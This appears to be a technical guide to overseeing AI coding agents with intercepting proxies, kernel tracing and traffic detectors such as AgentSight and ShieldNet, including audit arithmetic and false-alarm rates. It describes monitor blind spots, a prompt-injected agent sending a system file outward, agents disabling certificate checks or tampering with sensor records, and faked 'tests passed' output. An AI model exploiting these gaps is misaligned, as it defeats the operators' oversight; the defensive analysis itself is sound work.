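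Decryption helps because the full web address usually identifies the account or project. On a code host, a proxy that reads addresses can let the agent download from any public project but push only to the company's own. Git over HTTPS uses different addresses for fetching and pushing, so a rule can treat them differently even when both use POST. sbx now supports such rules, and Docker's *Inspect policy status and rules* lists them separately from rules that cover a whole destination.

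The proxy can apply only its destination rule to a pass-through host. The operator should therefore consider the worst thing someone could do with that host, as well as whether the agent has a good reason to use it. An agent may need both a public file-sharing service and a download-only mirror, but exempting the file-sharing service is far more dangerous.

### Actions that never reach the proxy

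Some actions leave nothing to decrypt, because the agent causes them on a machine whose traffic doesn't go through the operator's proxy.

Tools on the provider's servers are the most common case. Codex's web search is on by default, and it stays on when an operator cuts off network access for the commands Codex runs, because OpenAI controls search separately. In the default mode, search uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. If the user gives Codex full access to the machine, search switches to live results by default. In either mode, the operator can't use the local firewall to block search from using individual websites, but can turn search off in Codex's settings.

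Codex can also run entirely in OpenAI's cloud. The harness, commands and project files are then in containers that OpenAI manages, so a proxy on the company's network receives none of their traffic. The company has to rely on OpenAI's settings to control network access instead. By default, the setup stage can use the network to install packages, and the agent then works offline.

With a remote MCP server, the proxy can read the call and the reply but not what the server does in between. For example, when an agent closes a ticket in an issue tracker, the tracker might then email a customer and start a build. Yuan and colleagues exclude remote servers from their threat model because a remote server's malicious actions need not pass through the monitored machine.

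Even a local MCP server may run outside the sandbox. In Docker's design, the agent reaches its MCP servers through a gateway on the host. Local servers registered with this gateway also run on the host, so their own connections don't pass through the sandbox's network. According to Docker's *Architecture*, the rules for MCP calls are separate from the web proxy's. An operator who tests only the proxy could miss these servers.

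The host's browser is a smaller gap. A process in the sandbox can request that the host open a web address. Docker checks the address against the policy and logs the request, but the browser then loads the page outside the sandbox.

A push can also trigger activity that the proxy cannot record, even if it records the push itself. Many projects run automated builds on the code host's machines after each push, and those builds may open connections, use stored credentials and publish packages.

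The operator has to control these actions where they happen, by giving the agent narrow credentials for each service, turning off provider-side tools it doesn't need, and collecting each service's own audit records. The operator can start by listing every tool the agent has and the machine each one runs on. If that machine isn't behind the proxy, the proxy can record only the request and the reply.

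### Auditing the exemptions

Exemption lists tend to grow because people complain when a program breaks but not when an exemption is unnecessary. A regular audit limits this growth, as long as it counts the right thing. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a proxy handles 10,000 connections from a company's coding agents in one week. It decrypts 8,600, passes 1,100 through unread and fails to complete 300. The operator might report that the proxy inspects 86% of the traffic, but the percentage is very different when measured by data sent.

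| Outcome | Connections | Share of connections | Data sent | Share of data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypted | 8,600 | 86% | 860 MB | 21.5% |
| Passed through | 1,100 | 11% | 3,140 MB | 78.5% |
| Failed | 300 | 3% | Almost none | About 0% |

The decrypted connections sent 100 KB each on average, about the size of a typical model request. The passed-through connections averaged almost 3 MB because a few carried very large uploads. The proxy could inspect about a fifth of the outgoing data for secrets or source code.

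The operator then breaks the 1,100 connections down by host:

| Pass-through host | Connections | Data sent | Does it accept uploads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud storage | 30 | 1,900 MB | Yes, from any account holder |
| Public code host, over SSH | 170 | 640 MB | Yes, from any account holder |
| Company build cache | 200 | 580 MB | Yes, but only from company machines |
| Package mirror | 650 | 15 MB | No |
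| Company login service | 50 | 5 MB | No |

It makes more sense to start with the hosts that accept uploads from any account holder, sorted by the amount of data sent, than to sort all hosts by number of connections. The cloud storage service and the code host then come first. Together they account for 2% of all connections and 63.5% of all data sent. Sorting by connections would put the package mirror first, although it received less than 0.5% of the data.

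The operator may be able to make both the storage service and code host traffic readable. If the operator exempted the storage service because an upload tool rejected the proxy's certificate, adding the CA to that tool's settings might be enough. For the code host, the agents could use Git over HTTPS. With both changes, the proxy would decrypt 85% of the data sent instead of 21.5%. The share of connections it decrypts would rise only from 86% to 88%, so someone who tracked only connections would hardly notice the improvement.

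The amount of data sent helps set priorities, but a small transfer can still be unsafe. A private key takes up a few kilobytes, so the 5 MB sent to the login service could hold more than a thousand of them. The ranking therefore starts with who can receive the data. A secret sent to the company's login service is much less likely to reach an outsider than one sent to public storage.

The operator should sort the 300 failures by host and program. Perhaps 240 come from an MCP server that lacks the proxy's CA certificate, 45 from a tool that needs a client certificate, and 15 from a program that nobody recognises. One setting can fix the 240, but the operator should look at the 15 first. A fall in failures can also be a bad sign, because an agent may have turned off a program's certificate check to get it working. Those connections would then count as decrypted.

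An audit like this needs byte counts, which not every proxy records. Docker's log lists the host, the route, the matching rule, the time of the latest request and the number of requests, but not the amount of data. The operator can get byte counts from the firewall or the host machine's network counters.

The operator should record a named owner, a reason and an expiry date for each exemption, along with the program that needs it. When the exemption expires, the operator removes it in a test sandbox and runs the program again. If the program works, the operator can remove the exemption permanently. If it fails, the owner has to justify renewing the exemption or find a tool that works behind the proxy.

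## Reconstructing the agent's actions from captured traffic

A decrypted capture is hard to read. Responses arrive in small pieces, most requests repeat text from earlier ones, and a connection to a package registry doesn't show which tool call caused it. Software has to join the pieces, remove the repeated text, and match connections to tool calls before anyone can review what the agent did.

### Joining a streamed response

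Providers usually send the model's answer as a stream of short messages called events. Anthropic's *Streaming messages* sets out their order. Suppose the model asks the harness to install a missing package. The proxy receives the following:

1. A message_start event opens the response and names the model.
2. A content_block_start event opens the tool call. It contains the tool's name and an identifier, but no arguments yet.
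3. Several content_block_delta events carry the arguments as fragments of text. The word "install" might arrive as "inst" and "all".
4. A content_block_stop event closes the tool call, and the proxy can join the fragments and parse them.
5. A message_delta event gives the reason the model stopped, here to use a tool, and a message_stop event ends the response.

A detector should wait for step 4, because searching each fragment separately would miss a key or package name split across two of them.

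The parser also has to handle errors that arrive partway through a stream and event types that Anthropic adds later. Some tool calls never become valid. For example, according to Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming*, a response that reaches its length limit can end in the middle of an argument. The parser should keep such a fragment and mark it incomplete, because a reviewer may want to know what the model was about to request.

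### Matching results to calls

The harness runs the tool and sends the output in its next request, labelled with the identifier from the tool call. In Bolin's example from Codex, the model calls the shell tool to print a README file, and the next request contains the file's text with the same call_id as the call. The proxy needs this identifier to match outputs to calls, because a model can make several calls in one response, often to the same tool.

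When a tool runs on the provider's servers, the call and its result can both arrive in one response. In Anthropic's web search example, each result has a readable title and address, but the page's content is encrypted. The proxy can record which pages the search returned, but not the text the model received from them.

If a call has no matching result, the harness may have crashed or the proxy may have missed a request. A result without a matching call suggests that the proxy missed a response. When the harness resends the conversation, it includes the call, so the proxy can compare that copy with the one it relayed. If they differ, the harness or another relay has changed the call.

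### Storing a conversation that repeats itself

Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* describes its Messages interface as stateless, so the client always sends the full conversation. Codex originally did the same with OpenAI's interface.

The repetition soon fills a disk. Take the 80 KB first request from the capture by C# Corner, and assume that each later request is 5 KB longer than the one before. That growth figure is made up for the calculation, and the requests in the capture grew faster. If the first request is *a* KB and each later one adds *g* KB, then after *n* requests:

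- Total sent = *na* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2
- Distinct content = *a* + *g*(*n* − 1)

Over 100 turns, with one request per turn, the harness sends 8,000 + 24,750 = 32,750 KB, or about 32.8 MB. The last request is 575 KB and contains everything in the other 99, so more than 98% of the traffic is repetition. Over 200 turns, the total would rise to 115.5 MB but the distinct content only to 1,075 KB. (These figures leave out the model's final response, which no later request repeats, and assume that the harness never shortens the conversation.)

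The proxy can store each item once by computing a fingerprint of every message, tool call and result, and saving only items with new fingerprints. It then records each request as a list of fingerprints, which preserves exactly what the harness sent at each step.

Reviewers don't need to reread most of each captured request. C# Corner divides a Claude Code request into the system prompt, the tool definitions, the project's CLAUDE.md file of instructions and the conversation. The first three seldom change, so a viewer can hide them and flag any change. Codex adds a message to the conversation when the developer changes the sandbox settings or approval mode, according to Bolin. Investigators can therefore see from the history when the agent's permissions changed.

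Some captured requests are retries rather than new turns. In *I put a logging proxy in front of an LLM client*, slabb captured traffic from a client that silently resent the whole conversation after a server error. The proxy recorded two requests, but the application recorded one call. The client had put a retry count in a header, so the proxy could recognise the duplicate. Without checking that header, a reviewer might think the agent had asked the same thing twice.

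During compaction, the harness replaces a long conversation with a shorter version, and a simple parser would treat the shortened request as the start of another conversation. Codex has OpenAI's servers do the shortening, and they return an encrypted item that stands for the earlier work. The proxy can't read that item, so it has to rely on its stored copies of the earlier messages.

### When the provider keeps the conversation

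When Bolin described Codex in January 2026, it resent the whole conversation, but in most cases it no longer does. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reports that by April Codex had moved most of its model traffic to WebSocket mode. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open for messages in both directions. OpenAI's server keeps the recent conversation in memory, so the harness sends only the new items and the identifier of the previous response.

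In the example above, the harness would send closer to 575 KB than to 32.8 MB. Sending less data makes oversight harder, because each item passes through the proxy only once. If the proxy restarts mid-task, it may then receive a test result without the call or the prompt that led to it.

Sometimes the client sends the full conversation over the network again. According to OpenAI's *WebSocket mode*, a client that has turned off storage must do this if the server no longer has the previous response in memory. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar mode in which the server closes each connection after 25 minutes, and a client without stored responses then starts again with the full input. A proxy that closed its open connections after a restart could probably trigger such a resend, but the operator should test this with the harness in use.

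If the client has left storage on, it can reconnect by sending just an identifier, so the proxy doesn't get a second copy of the earlier conversation. Any missing text may still be available from the provider, since OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default and lets the account holder retrieve them. OpenAI's conversation objects last beyond 30 days and work across sessions and devices, so a capture from one machine may contain only the latest part of a conversation.

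In WebSocket mode, one connection can carry several conversations. It can have up to 16 responses in progress at once, with their events mixed together. The parser can sort events by stream_id, but a new stream can branch off from a response in another, so the parser must also follow the previous_response_id. Clients can also send tools and instructions in a warm-up request that produces no answer, so a parser that ignores requests without answers could lose the agent's instructions.

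### What the model traffic leaves out

Reviewers often want to know why an agent chose a command, but the proxy can't show them. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Clients can request a summary written by a different model. By default, Claude 5 and later models return no reasoning text, only an encrypted copy of the reasoning for the client to send back.

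OpenAI's responses also include a count of reasoning tokens (tokens are the units of text that models process). OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a sample response in which 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. The count shows roughly how much the model reasoned before a decision, but not what the reasoning contained. A proxy could change requests to ask for summaries of the reasoning, but it would then no longer relay the traffic unchanged.

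Captured traffic doesn't prove that a reported result is true. The harness writes the tool result, usually by copying what the program printed. A message that all tests passed looks the same whether the tests ran, a script printed that line without running them, or a faulty harness returned an old result. Matching identifiers show only which call the result is labeled as answering. Tool traffic can support some claims, such as that a package was downloaded, but for a local test the operator needs kernel records or a second run of the tests.

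### Requests that the harness did not show

Model traffic can also contain more than the harness reports. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from tests of how well agents repair security bugs. The researchers sent Claude Code's model requests through LiteLLM, a gateway that relays requests to model providers. Some tasks took tens of minutes longer than expected, even though the agent's commands finished in under a second when the researchers ran them by hand.

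According to the gateway's request log, Claude Code was sending a request to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, before every shell command, in addition to its requests to the main model. Le and colleagues identified these as safety checks on the commands. They had not configured the gateway to route requests to the smaller model, so each check timed out after about 120 seconds, and Claude Code then ran the command anyway.

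Neither the harness's output nor its logs contained these requests. Someone with only those records would probably have thought the model was slow and would not have known that a safety check was failing. Le and colleagues fixed the problem with an environment variable that sent the checks to a model the gateway could reach. Other versions of Claude Code may behave differently.

The finding depended on the gateway logging requests it could not deliver, which some proxies may not do. An operator should log these undelivered requests and list every model name the harness requests. The parser should separate the checks from the agent's own turns, because otherwise each shell command will look like two decisions.

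### Linking a connection to its cause

Suppose three programs in one container connect to the same code host within a second. The proxy has the container's address and a port number for each connection, but not the name of the program that opened it. A token for each run, such as the one in V7's system, identifies the run but not the tool call that led to the connection.

Headers give some clues about which program sent a request. The client in slabb's capture listed its programming language, version, operating system and processor type in every request, which could distinguish the harness from a Python script. But the client writes these headers itself, so they don't prove where a request came from. Timing also helps when a download immediately follows an install command, though less so when several sub-agents are working at once.

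A sub-agent's model requests are particularly hard to separate from its parent's because both may come from the same process. Anthropic's harness labels a sub-agent's events with the identifier of the tool call that started it, but these labels are in the harness's own output, so a proxy has to infer the link. It can do this, for instance, by finding a new conversation whose first message repeats the task in the parent's tool call.

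### How AgentSight links text to actions

AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues published in August 2025, monitors an agent from the machine where it runs. One set of eBPF probes copies unencrypted text from the functions that an encryption library uses to send and receive data. Another set records when the agent's processes start programs, open files or make connections.

AgentSight then applies three rules to link the model's responses to these events:

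- **Process lineage:** it follows each new process back to the process that started it.
- **Temporal proximity:** it looks for actions within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a response.
- **Argument matching:** it looks for filenames, web addresses or commands from the response in the arguments of later system calls.

When the model issues a command to install a package, the harness starts a shell almost immediately, with the command in the shell's arguments. The package manager may not contact the registry until several seconds later, but it descends from that shell, so AgentSight can still link the connection to the model's command. A second language model then reviews the linked events for suspicious activity.

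Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the system on three cases. In the first, a project's README led an agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the reviewing model gave the sequence a high attack score because the upload didn't fit the task. In the second, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments, and the reviewing model identified the loop. In the third, six Claude Code sub-agents worked on one project, and the record of 3,153 merged events showed that they delayed each other by locking files.

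These cases show that the links can be useful, but the paper does not measure false links or false alarms. Zheng and colleagues say the rules "definitively" establish causes, which is too strong because two sub-agents that run similar commands at the same moment could satisfy the timing and argument rules for each other's responses.

AgentSight's overhead is better documented. With it running, Claude Code took 3.4% longer to study a project, 4.9% longer to write code and 0.4% longer to compile a project, an average of 2.9%. The "under 3%" that Zheng and colleagues report is therefore an average, which two of the three tasks exceeded. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured AgentSight again with a newer Claude Code and found slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on similar tasks, which also average 2.9%. Both teams ran each task only a few times, so the differences between tasks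 may be partly noise.

### Actions that happen later

Bao and colleagues point out that AgentSight's rules fail when an action is delayed. If an agent adds a job to the system's scheduler, the scheduler may run it an hour later, after the agent has exited. By then the time window has closed, and the job's process doesn't descend from the agent. The guardscope researchers also found scheduled jobs hard to cover.

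AgentLoupe therefore attaches a label to each exchange with the model. Any process that the agent starts inherits the label, as does any file that the process writes and any process that later opens or runs the file. A new prompt gets a new label, with a reference to the old one if the two are connected. Without new labels, one label would gradually spread to everything on the machine.

In one test, AgentLoupe linked a connection made by a scheduled script to the model exchange that created the script. In another, it linked a command in one session to an instruction file that an agent had altered in an earlier session. AgentLoupe slowed the three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%.

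This improves on matching by time, but the evidence for it is limited. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. They base their claim that AgentSight would miss both cases on its design, and leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work. AgentLoupe also keeps only about 128 KiB of each captured TLS record, so parts of a long request may be missing, though it flags when this happens.

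### AgentSight or an intercepting proxy

AgentSight needs no interception CA, so the harness still checks the real server's certificate, but the operator has to trust a program with root privileges on the agent's machine. The sensor and its records are on that machine too, so an agent that also gains root privileges could tamper with both, even though Zheng and colleagues call the points AgentSight observes "tamper-proof". A proxy can run on a separate machine that the agent can't access. Both AgentSight and a proxy collect prompts and credentials that need protection.

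AgentSight records local actions that never reach a proxy, including file changes, and certificate pinning and ignored proxy settings don't affect it. But it can read encrypted traffic only if it can find the encryption functions inside the program. According to Zheng and colleagues' documentation for version 1.0.29, released in August 2026, it can't capture Cursor's traffic this way, so it reads Cursor's session files instead. It also reads session files for other agents on Windows and macOS, and for its live view on Linux when it lacks the necessary privileges. Session files contain what the harness recorded, so they aren't independent evidence, and the operator should check which source produced a record before relying on it.

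Both tools need upkeep. A proxy's operator maintains certificates, routes and exemptions. AgentSight avoids these, but harness updates can still break it. Claude Code and Node.js include their encryption libraries in their own program files, so early users who looked for a shared system library captured nothing. AgentSight 1.0.29 searches the program files automatically when it launches the agent. Both tools also need new parsers when a provider changes its message format, as OpenAI did with WebSocket mode.

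The biggest practical difference is that AgentSight only observes and can't withhold a tool call or refuse an upload, so an operator who needs to block actions still needs a proxy or another control. AgentSight and a proxy work well together in a Linux sandbox, where the proxy controls what may leave and the kernel events identify the process that tried to send it.

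## Detecting harmful actions in the traffic

A proxy turns the traffic into a readable record, but one coding task can produce dozens of requests of 100 KB each. People can read only a small part of that record, so software has to choose which part they check for harmful actions. The table compares four kinds of detector, which an operator can combine.

| Detector | What it needs | What it catches best | Main cost |
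|---|---|---|---|
| Destination rule | The server's name, or the full web address after decryption | Connections to unapproved places | Keeping the list up to date |
| Content rule | Decrypted requests that software can parse | Known secrets, destructive commands, unusual volumes of data | Writing a rule for each case, and harmless lookalikes |
| Language-model judge | Decrypted requests and a written policy | Requests that nobody wrote a rule for | Time and money for each request |
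| Trained detector | Many labelled examples of harmless and harmful activity | Patterns spread over many events | Collecting the examples, and errors on unfamiliar traffic |

### Rules about destinations and content

Of the available checks, destination rules need the least computation. *CrabTrap* describes an intercepting proxy that Brex, a corporate-card company, built for its own agents. Its rules compare each web address with a pattern, which takes microseconds. Most of the work is in compiling the list of allowed destinations. GitHub supplies a recommended list for its Copilot agent, which covers the package registries of 12 programming languages, common container registries, operating-system repositories and a few other kinds of host. Customers can add a whole domain or just one path, such as a single project's folder on the company's package server. According to Anthropic, Claude Code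 asks the developer the first time a sandboxed command needs a new domain. In auto mode, a second model reviews the domain instead.

A content rule examines what the agent sends. Deno's *Claw Patrol* describes a gateway that parses web requests, database queries and commands to Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. Deno, which runs hosting services for developers, wanted its agents to read a production database but never delete a table, so the gateway's rules can check a query's operation and the tables involved. One rule from Deno's own configuration refuses every request for Kubernetes secrets. The software's documentation, Deno's *clawpatrol* (2026), also mentions a rule that pauses a deletion until a person approves it.

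A rule can catch leaked credentials by searching for the standard formats of common keys, but this also flags the made-up keys in documentation and test files. Checking for the company's actual keys, which the proxy can store as keyed fingerprints, causes fewer false alarms. This check is most informative when the agent holds only placeholders, as it does behind Deno's gateway, because a real key in an outgoing message is then unlikely to have an innocent explanation. The rule should report each key only once per destination. Otherwise, if the harness resends the conversation each turn, a key that the agent reads on turn 10 of 100 could set off 90 alerts.

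Volume rules work better on daily totals for each host than on single requests, since a large upload can consist of many small ones.

Rules miss whatever the people who wrote them didn't anticipate. Yuan and colleagues tried Suricata, a widely used program that compares traffic with signatures of known attacks, on a large set of malicious MCP tools. It raised no false alarms, but its score implies that it detected only about 3% of the malicious tools.

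### Language models as judges

CrabTrap passes a request to a language model when no rule matches. The model receives the request's method, web address, headers and body, along with a plain-English policy for that agent, and returns a decision with a reason. In one production use, fewer than 3% of requests reached the model, because Brex had turned the common patterns into rules.

A separate tool can draft the policy from a few days of the agent's traffic. Brex reports that these drafts agreed with human judgment on "the vast majority" of the requests it had set aside for testing, but gives no figure. A policy learned this way may permit something the agent was already doing wrong, so a person should read it before it is used. CrabTrap can replay old requests against a new policy to show which decisions would change.

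The judge receives at most 16 KB of a request body, with a warning if anything is missing. That is enough for many calls to business services, but the coding agent's model requests described earlier were 80 to 130 KB, so the judge would miss most of each one. According to AI Engineer's notes on a conference talk about Claw Patrol, CrabTrap also passes responses back without inspecting them. CrabTrap can therefore refuse an upload but can't withhold a tool call in a model's response that deletes a local file.

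Text inside a request may also influence the judge. CrabTrap sends the request as structured data to keep it separate from the policy. The structure marks where the untrusted text begins and ends, but the model still has to read that text and could follow an instruction in it. Brex's claim that this design prevents prompt injection is therefore too strong.

Deno's gateway can combine a model judge with human review. When an agent drafts a reply to a customer, a model checks the reply's tone and formatting, and then an employee approves or edits it. This is reasonable for a few important messages a day, but it would be impractical for every package download.

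### Detectors trained on examples

A trained detector learns from sessions labelled as harmless or attacked. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained several detectors on 4,402 agent sessions. In 3,797 of them, an attacker had altered a tool's arguments, its results or both. The main score was AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

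In Zavrak's tests, the text of the calls mattered much more than the sophistication of the model. A detector that read the arguments and results scored 0.917. The same design scored 0.640 when it had only the tools' names, the length of each result and a number computed from the arguments. An older, simpler method that combines many decision trees scored 0.975, catching 92.7% of the attacks and flagging 7.1% of harmless sessions.

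The score without text also depended on how Zavrak divided the data. It rose from 0.640 to 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, because a detector could then learn which tools went with which task. Anyone evaluating a trained detector should therefore check that it was tested on tasks that were not in its training data.

Zavrak's main design caught just 36.8% of attacks that changed only a tool's arguments. For a coding agent, such an attack might change one package name in an ordinary install command. The attacked sessions also all came from one model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so the detector may have learned something about that model's writing style. The detector judges a session only after it has ended, so it is suitable for audits but can't prevent harmful actions.

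### How ShieldNet works

The malicious tools that ShieldNet looks for appear to work normally. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a tool that tells the time returned the correct time but also copied a network device's configuration. Someone who read only the request and the answer would have found nothing wrong.

To test for this, the researchers collected 139 real MCP servers with 1,226 tools. They inserted attack code into the tools, one attack at a time, and left the tools' descriptions and outputs unchanged. The 29 kinds of attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They include sending data out, scanning nearby machines and taking disguised commands from an outside server. An agent then used each tool for an ordinary request.

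ShieldNet examines each run of a tool in four steps:

1. The system records every packet, and an intercepting proxy decrypts the web requests.
2. Software converts the packets into events, such as a name lookup or the start of a TLS connection, each with its time, addresses and ports.
3. The software inserts the decrypted requests and responses into the same sequence, in order of time. It keeps the packet events beside them, because replacing packets with their decrypted versions could remove the wrong ones.
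4. A small language model reads the sequence as lines of text and answers either "benign" or the name of an attack.

The model is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), which is tiny by current standards. The researchers trained it on 6,019 cases from 30 of the servers and tested it on the other 109. It takes about one second per run on a single graphics card, so the operator doesn't have to send decrypted traffic to another company. GPT-5.2 took about three seconds on the same task and used an average of 14,200 input tokens per run.

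### The results, and how to read them

Yuan and colleagues mainly report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious cases that the detector flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 can be misleading when nearly all cases are malicious. Of the 19,937 cases in the final comparison, 18,945 were malicious and 992 were harmless. A detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 95% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.974. Safe-NID, an existing detector, flagged every case and got this score.

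Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the harmless cases the same weight as the malicious ones:

Balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. A detector that flags every case, or no cases, has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

For whole tools, ShieldNet had an F1 of 0.998, a false positive rate of 2.2% and a balanced accuracy of 0.987. The researchers counted a tool as flagged if ShieldNet flagged any of its runs. The table gives results for single runs, where false positive rates are lower because each harmless tool has fewer chances to be flagged.

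| Detector | What it read | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The agent's trace | 1.1% | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.2 | The agent's trace | 0.5% | 0.011 |
| Suricata | Network traffic | 0% | 0.062 |
| Safe-NID | Network traffic | 100% | 0.974 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Network traffic | 13.3% | 0.855 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Network traffic | 12.7% | 0.853 |
| Qwen3, without the extra training | Network traffic | 84.7% | 0.774 |
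| ShieldNet | Network traffic | 0.8% | 0.995 |

The agent's trace is its record of tool calls and results. Judging by its scores, GPT-4.1 flagged about 1% of both malicious and harmless runs, which is no better than guessing. For whole tools, the models that read the trace had an F1 of at most 0.05.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra did much better with the network record but flagged 26.5% to 28.4% of harmless tools. Most of these errors came from ARP messages, which machines on a local network regularly broadcast to find which machine has a given address. The models misclassified this routine traffic as a scan. ShieldNet had learned from its training examples that containers send these messages all the time, while the large models had only a short prompt with a list of attacks. A sentence about ARP in that prompt might have removed many of their errors, so the gap between them and ShieldNet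 reflects knowledge of the local network at least as much as any difference in ability.

ShieldNet also detected three kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of its training, with F1 scores between 0.949 and 0.982. It often mislabeled them as related attacks from its training, which hardly matters for an alert. Yuan and colleagues say it detected them because the model learned what normal traffic is and flags whatever doesn't fit. If so, harmless tools with unusual traffic will also cause alarms. Most of the 22 harmless tools that ShieldNet flagged exchange a lot of data with outside services, such as advertising platforms, social networks and market-data feeds.

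### What decryption adds

Yuan and colleagues also ran ShieldNet without the decrypted requests. It still caught almost every attack, but its false positive rate for whole tools rose from 2.2% to 89.7%. Its balanced accuracy fell to 0.551, barely above chance, although its F1 was still 0.977. Without decryption, the agent's ordinary calls to its model looked like encrypted connections carrying data to an outside server, and the classifier could no longer distinguish them from data theft.

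When the researchers gave the model raw, undecrypted packets instead of events, balanced accuracy rose to 0.669 but F1 fell to 0.829. The packet records were often too long for the model, so the system cut them off, which removed both evidence of attacks and material that had caused false alarms.

This is strong evidence that ShieldNet needs decryption, but it comes from one classifier. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, tested 13 methods for analysing encrypted traffic on complete agent tasks, of which 189 were harmless and 20 involved misuse such as attacking a website or writing malicious code. Every method was more than 90% accurate, but flagging nothing would also have been 90.4% accurate. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half of the malicious tasks. One of the better ones caught 17 of the 20 and raised two false alarms.

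Four methods detected nearly every attack on a website but none of the tasks that involved writing malicious code or escaping from a sandbox. Website attacks produce distinctive bursts of connections. The other two kinds of misuse produce much the same traffic as normal programming, and the difference is in text that the methods could not read. This is a particular problem for overseeing coding agents, because writing malicious code resembles their ordinary work.

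Li and colleagues hid the network addresses from the detection methods so that the methods could not memorise which servers went with which task. An operator would have those addresses and might do better. There were only 20 malicious tasks, so each one changes the detection rate by five percentage points, and small differences between the methods mean little. Still, both studies found it hard to detect theft or malicious code from encrypted traffic without either missing many cases or flagging a lot of harmless work.

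### Harms that ShieldNet's test leaves out

The researchers chose the 29 attacks because they are visible on the network, and they kept a malicious case only when the capture confirmed that the attack had run. ShieldNet's recall therefore applies only to network-visible attacks. Of the five example harms, the benchmark covers hidden code in tools, along with any leaked secrets or scans that result from it. It doesn't cover deleting local files or committing a backdoor.

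The design also explains why the models that read the trace scored poorly. The inserted code left the tools' outputs unchanged, so the trace contained no evidence of what it did. Those models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, were older than the best ones that read the network record, but a newer model would have had the same problem. When the agent's own model decides to upload a secret, the command is normally in the trace, and a judge that reads it could score far above 0.05. The result is a good reason to add network monitoring for third-party tools, but not to stop reading the trace.

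Yuan and colleagues excluded remote MCP servers and attacks that wait for a later trigger. An attack that begins a week after the tool is installed might produce the same packets as an immediate one, but the detector would have to be running at the time to catch it.

A classifier could also learn to recognise the marker that the researchers used to confirm each attack, instead of the attack itself. In the paper's April version, every inserted script performed a small extra action, such as sending a ping, to prove that it had run. When Yuan and colleagues later removed this marker from the input, the classifier still caught 99.4% of the attacks, so the marker can't explain much of ShieldNet's accuracy.

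The false alarm rate is less certain than recall because it was estimated from only 992 harmless tools. Given sampling error alone, the true rate for similar tools could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 3.3%. The rate could be higher at a company whose tools contact many outside services.

### About 80 false alarms for one true one

In the benchmark, 95% of cases were malicious. In normal use, malicious runs should be very rare, and this changes what an alert means.

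Suppose a company's agents run tools 10,000 times a day, and one of those runs is malicious. ShieldNet's false positive rate for single runs is 0.8%, so the other 9,999 runs produce about 80 false alarms. ShieldNet will almost certainly flag the malicious run, so about one alert in 81, or 1.2%, is real. In the benchmark, more than 99.9% of its alerts were real because a much larger share of the runs was malicious.

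At five minutes per alert, someone would spend almost seven hours a day on reviews. GPT-6 Astra's false positive rate of 13.3% would produce about 1,330 false alarms a day, which nobody would read. To produce only one false alarm for each true one, a detector would need a false positive rate of 0.01%, one-eightieth of ShieldNet's.

The figure of one malicious run in 10,000 is invented, but OpenAI's experience suggests that serious alerts can be at least that rare. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI used a language model to monitor its internal coding agents for five months. The monitor examined tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work from start to finish) and raised moderate alerts on about 1,000 conversations, or fewer than one per 10,000 trajectories. Many of those conversations were deliberate tests by staff, and no alert reached the highest level. A detector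 with a false positive rate of 0.8% would have raised at least 80,000 false alarms on the same trajectories.

The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. The overlap is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so this result doesn't show how many subtler problems the monitor missed.

False alarms are easier to manage if they come from the same few tools. For example, a tool that posts to a social network may set off the detector every time it runs. After the first review, the operator can record the hosts the tool is supposed to contact. Yuan and colleagues suggest such a list for each server. The operator should exempt only the tool's traffic to those hosts, because exempting all its traffic would hide an attack if someone later compromised the tool.

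A second detector can also filter the alerts. If it wrongly confirmed only 10% of the false alarms, the 80 would fall to eight. But this works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. Of the 22 harmless tools that ShieldNet flagged, it labelled 15 as ARP scans. The large models made the same mistake, so using one of them as the second detector might remove few of the alarms. A check based on other information, such as whether the developer asked for anything that requires the connection, would probably help more.

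### What a faster alert costs

The results so far come from complete runs, which ShieldNet classified after the tool had finished. ShieldNet can also work while a tool is running, repeatedly classifying the most recent events and raising an alert as soon as any group of them looks malicious. Yuan and colleagues tried three group sizes. The last column applies each size's false positive rate to 10,000 harmless runs.

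| Events in each group | False positive rate | Attacks detected | Average delay | False alarms in 10,000 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9% | 99.4% | 5.8 seconds | 290 |
| 50 | 10.1% | 99.6% | 2.7 seconds | 1,010 |
| 30 | 16.5% | 99.7% | 0.4 seconds | 1,650 |

Smaller groups fill up sooner, so the alert comes earlier. But they give the classifier less context, and each run contains more of them, which creates more chances for a false alarm. Recall barely changes, so almost the only drawback is the increase in false alarms.

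Yuan and colleagues measured ShieldNet's alert delay from the moment the attack was complete. Even at the fastest setting, the average alert comes 0.4 seconds after that, too late to prevent harm such as the leak of a secret. ShieldNet only raises alerts, and Yuan and colleagues leave blocking to future work.

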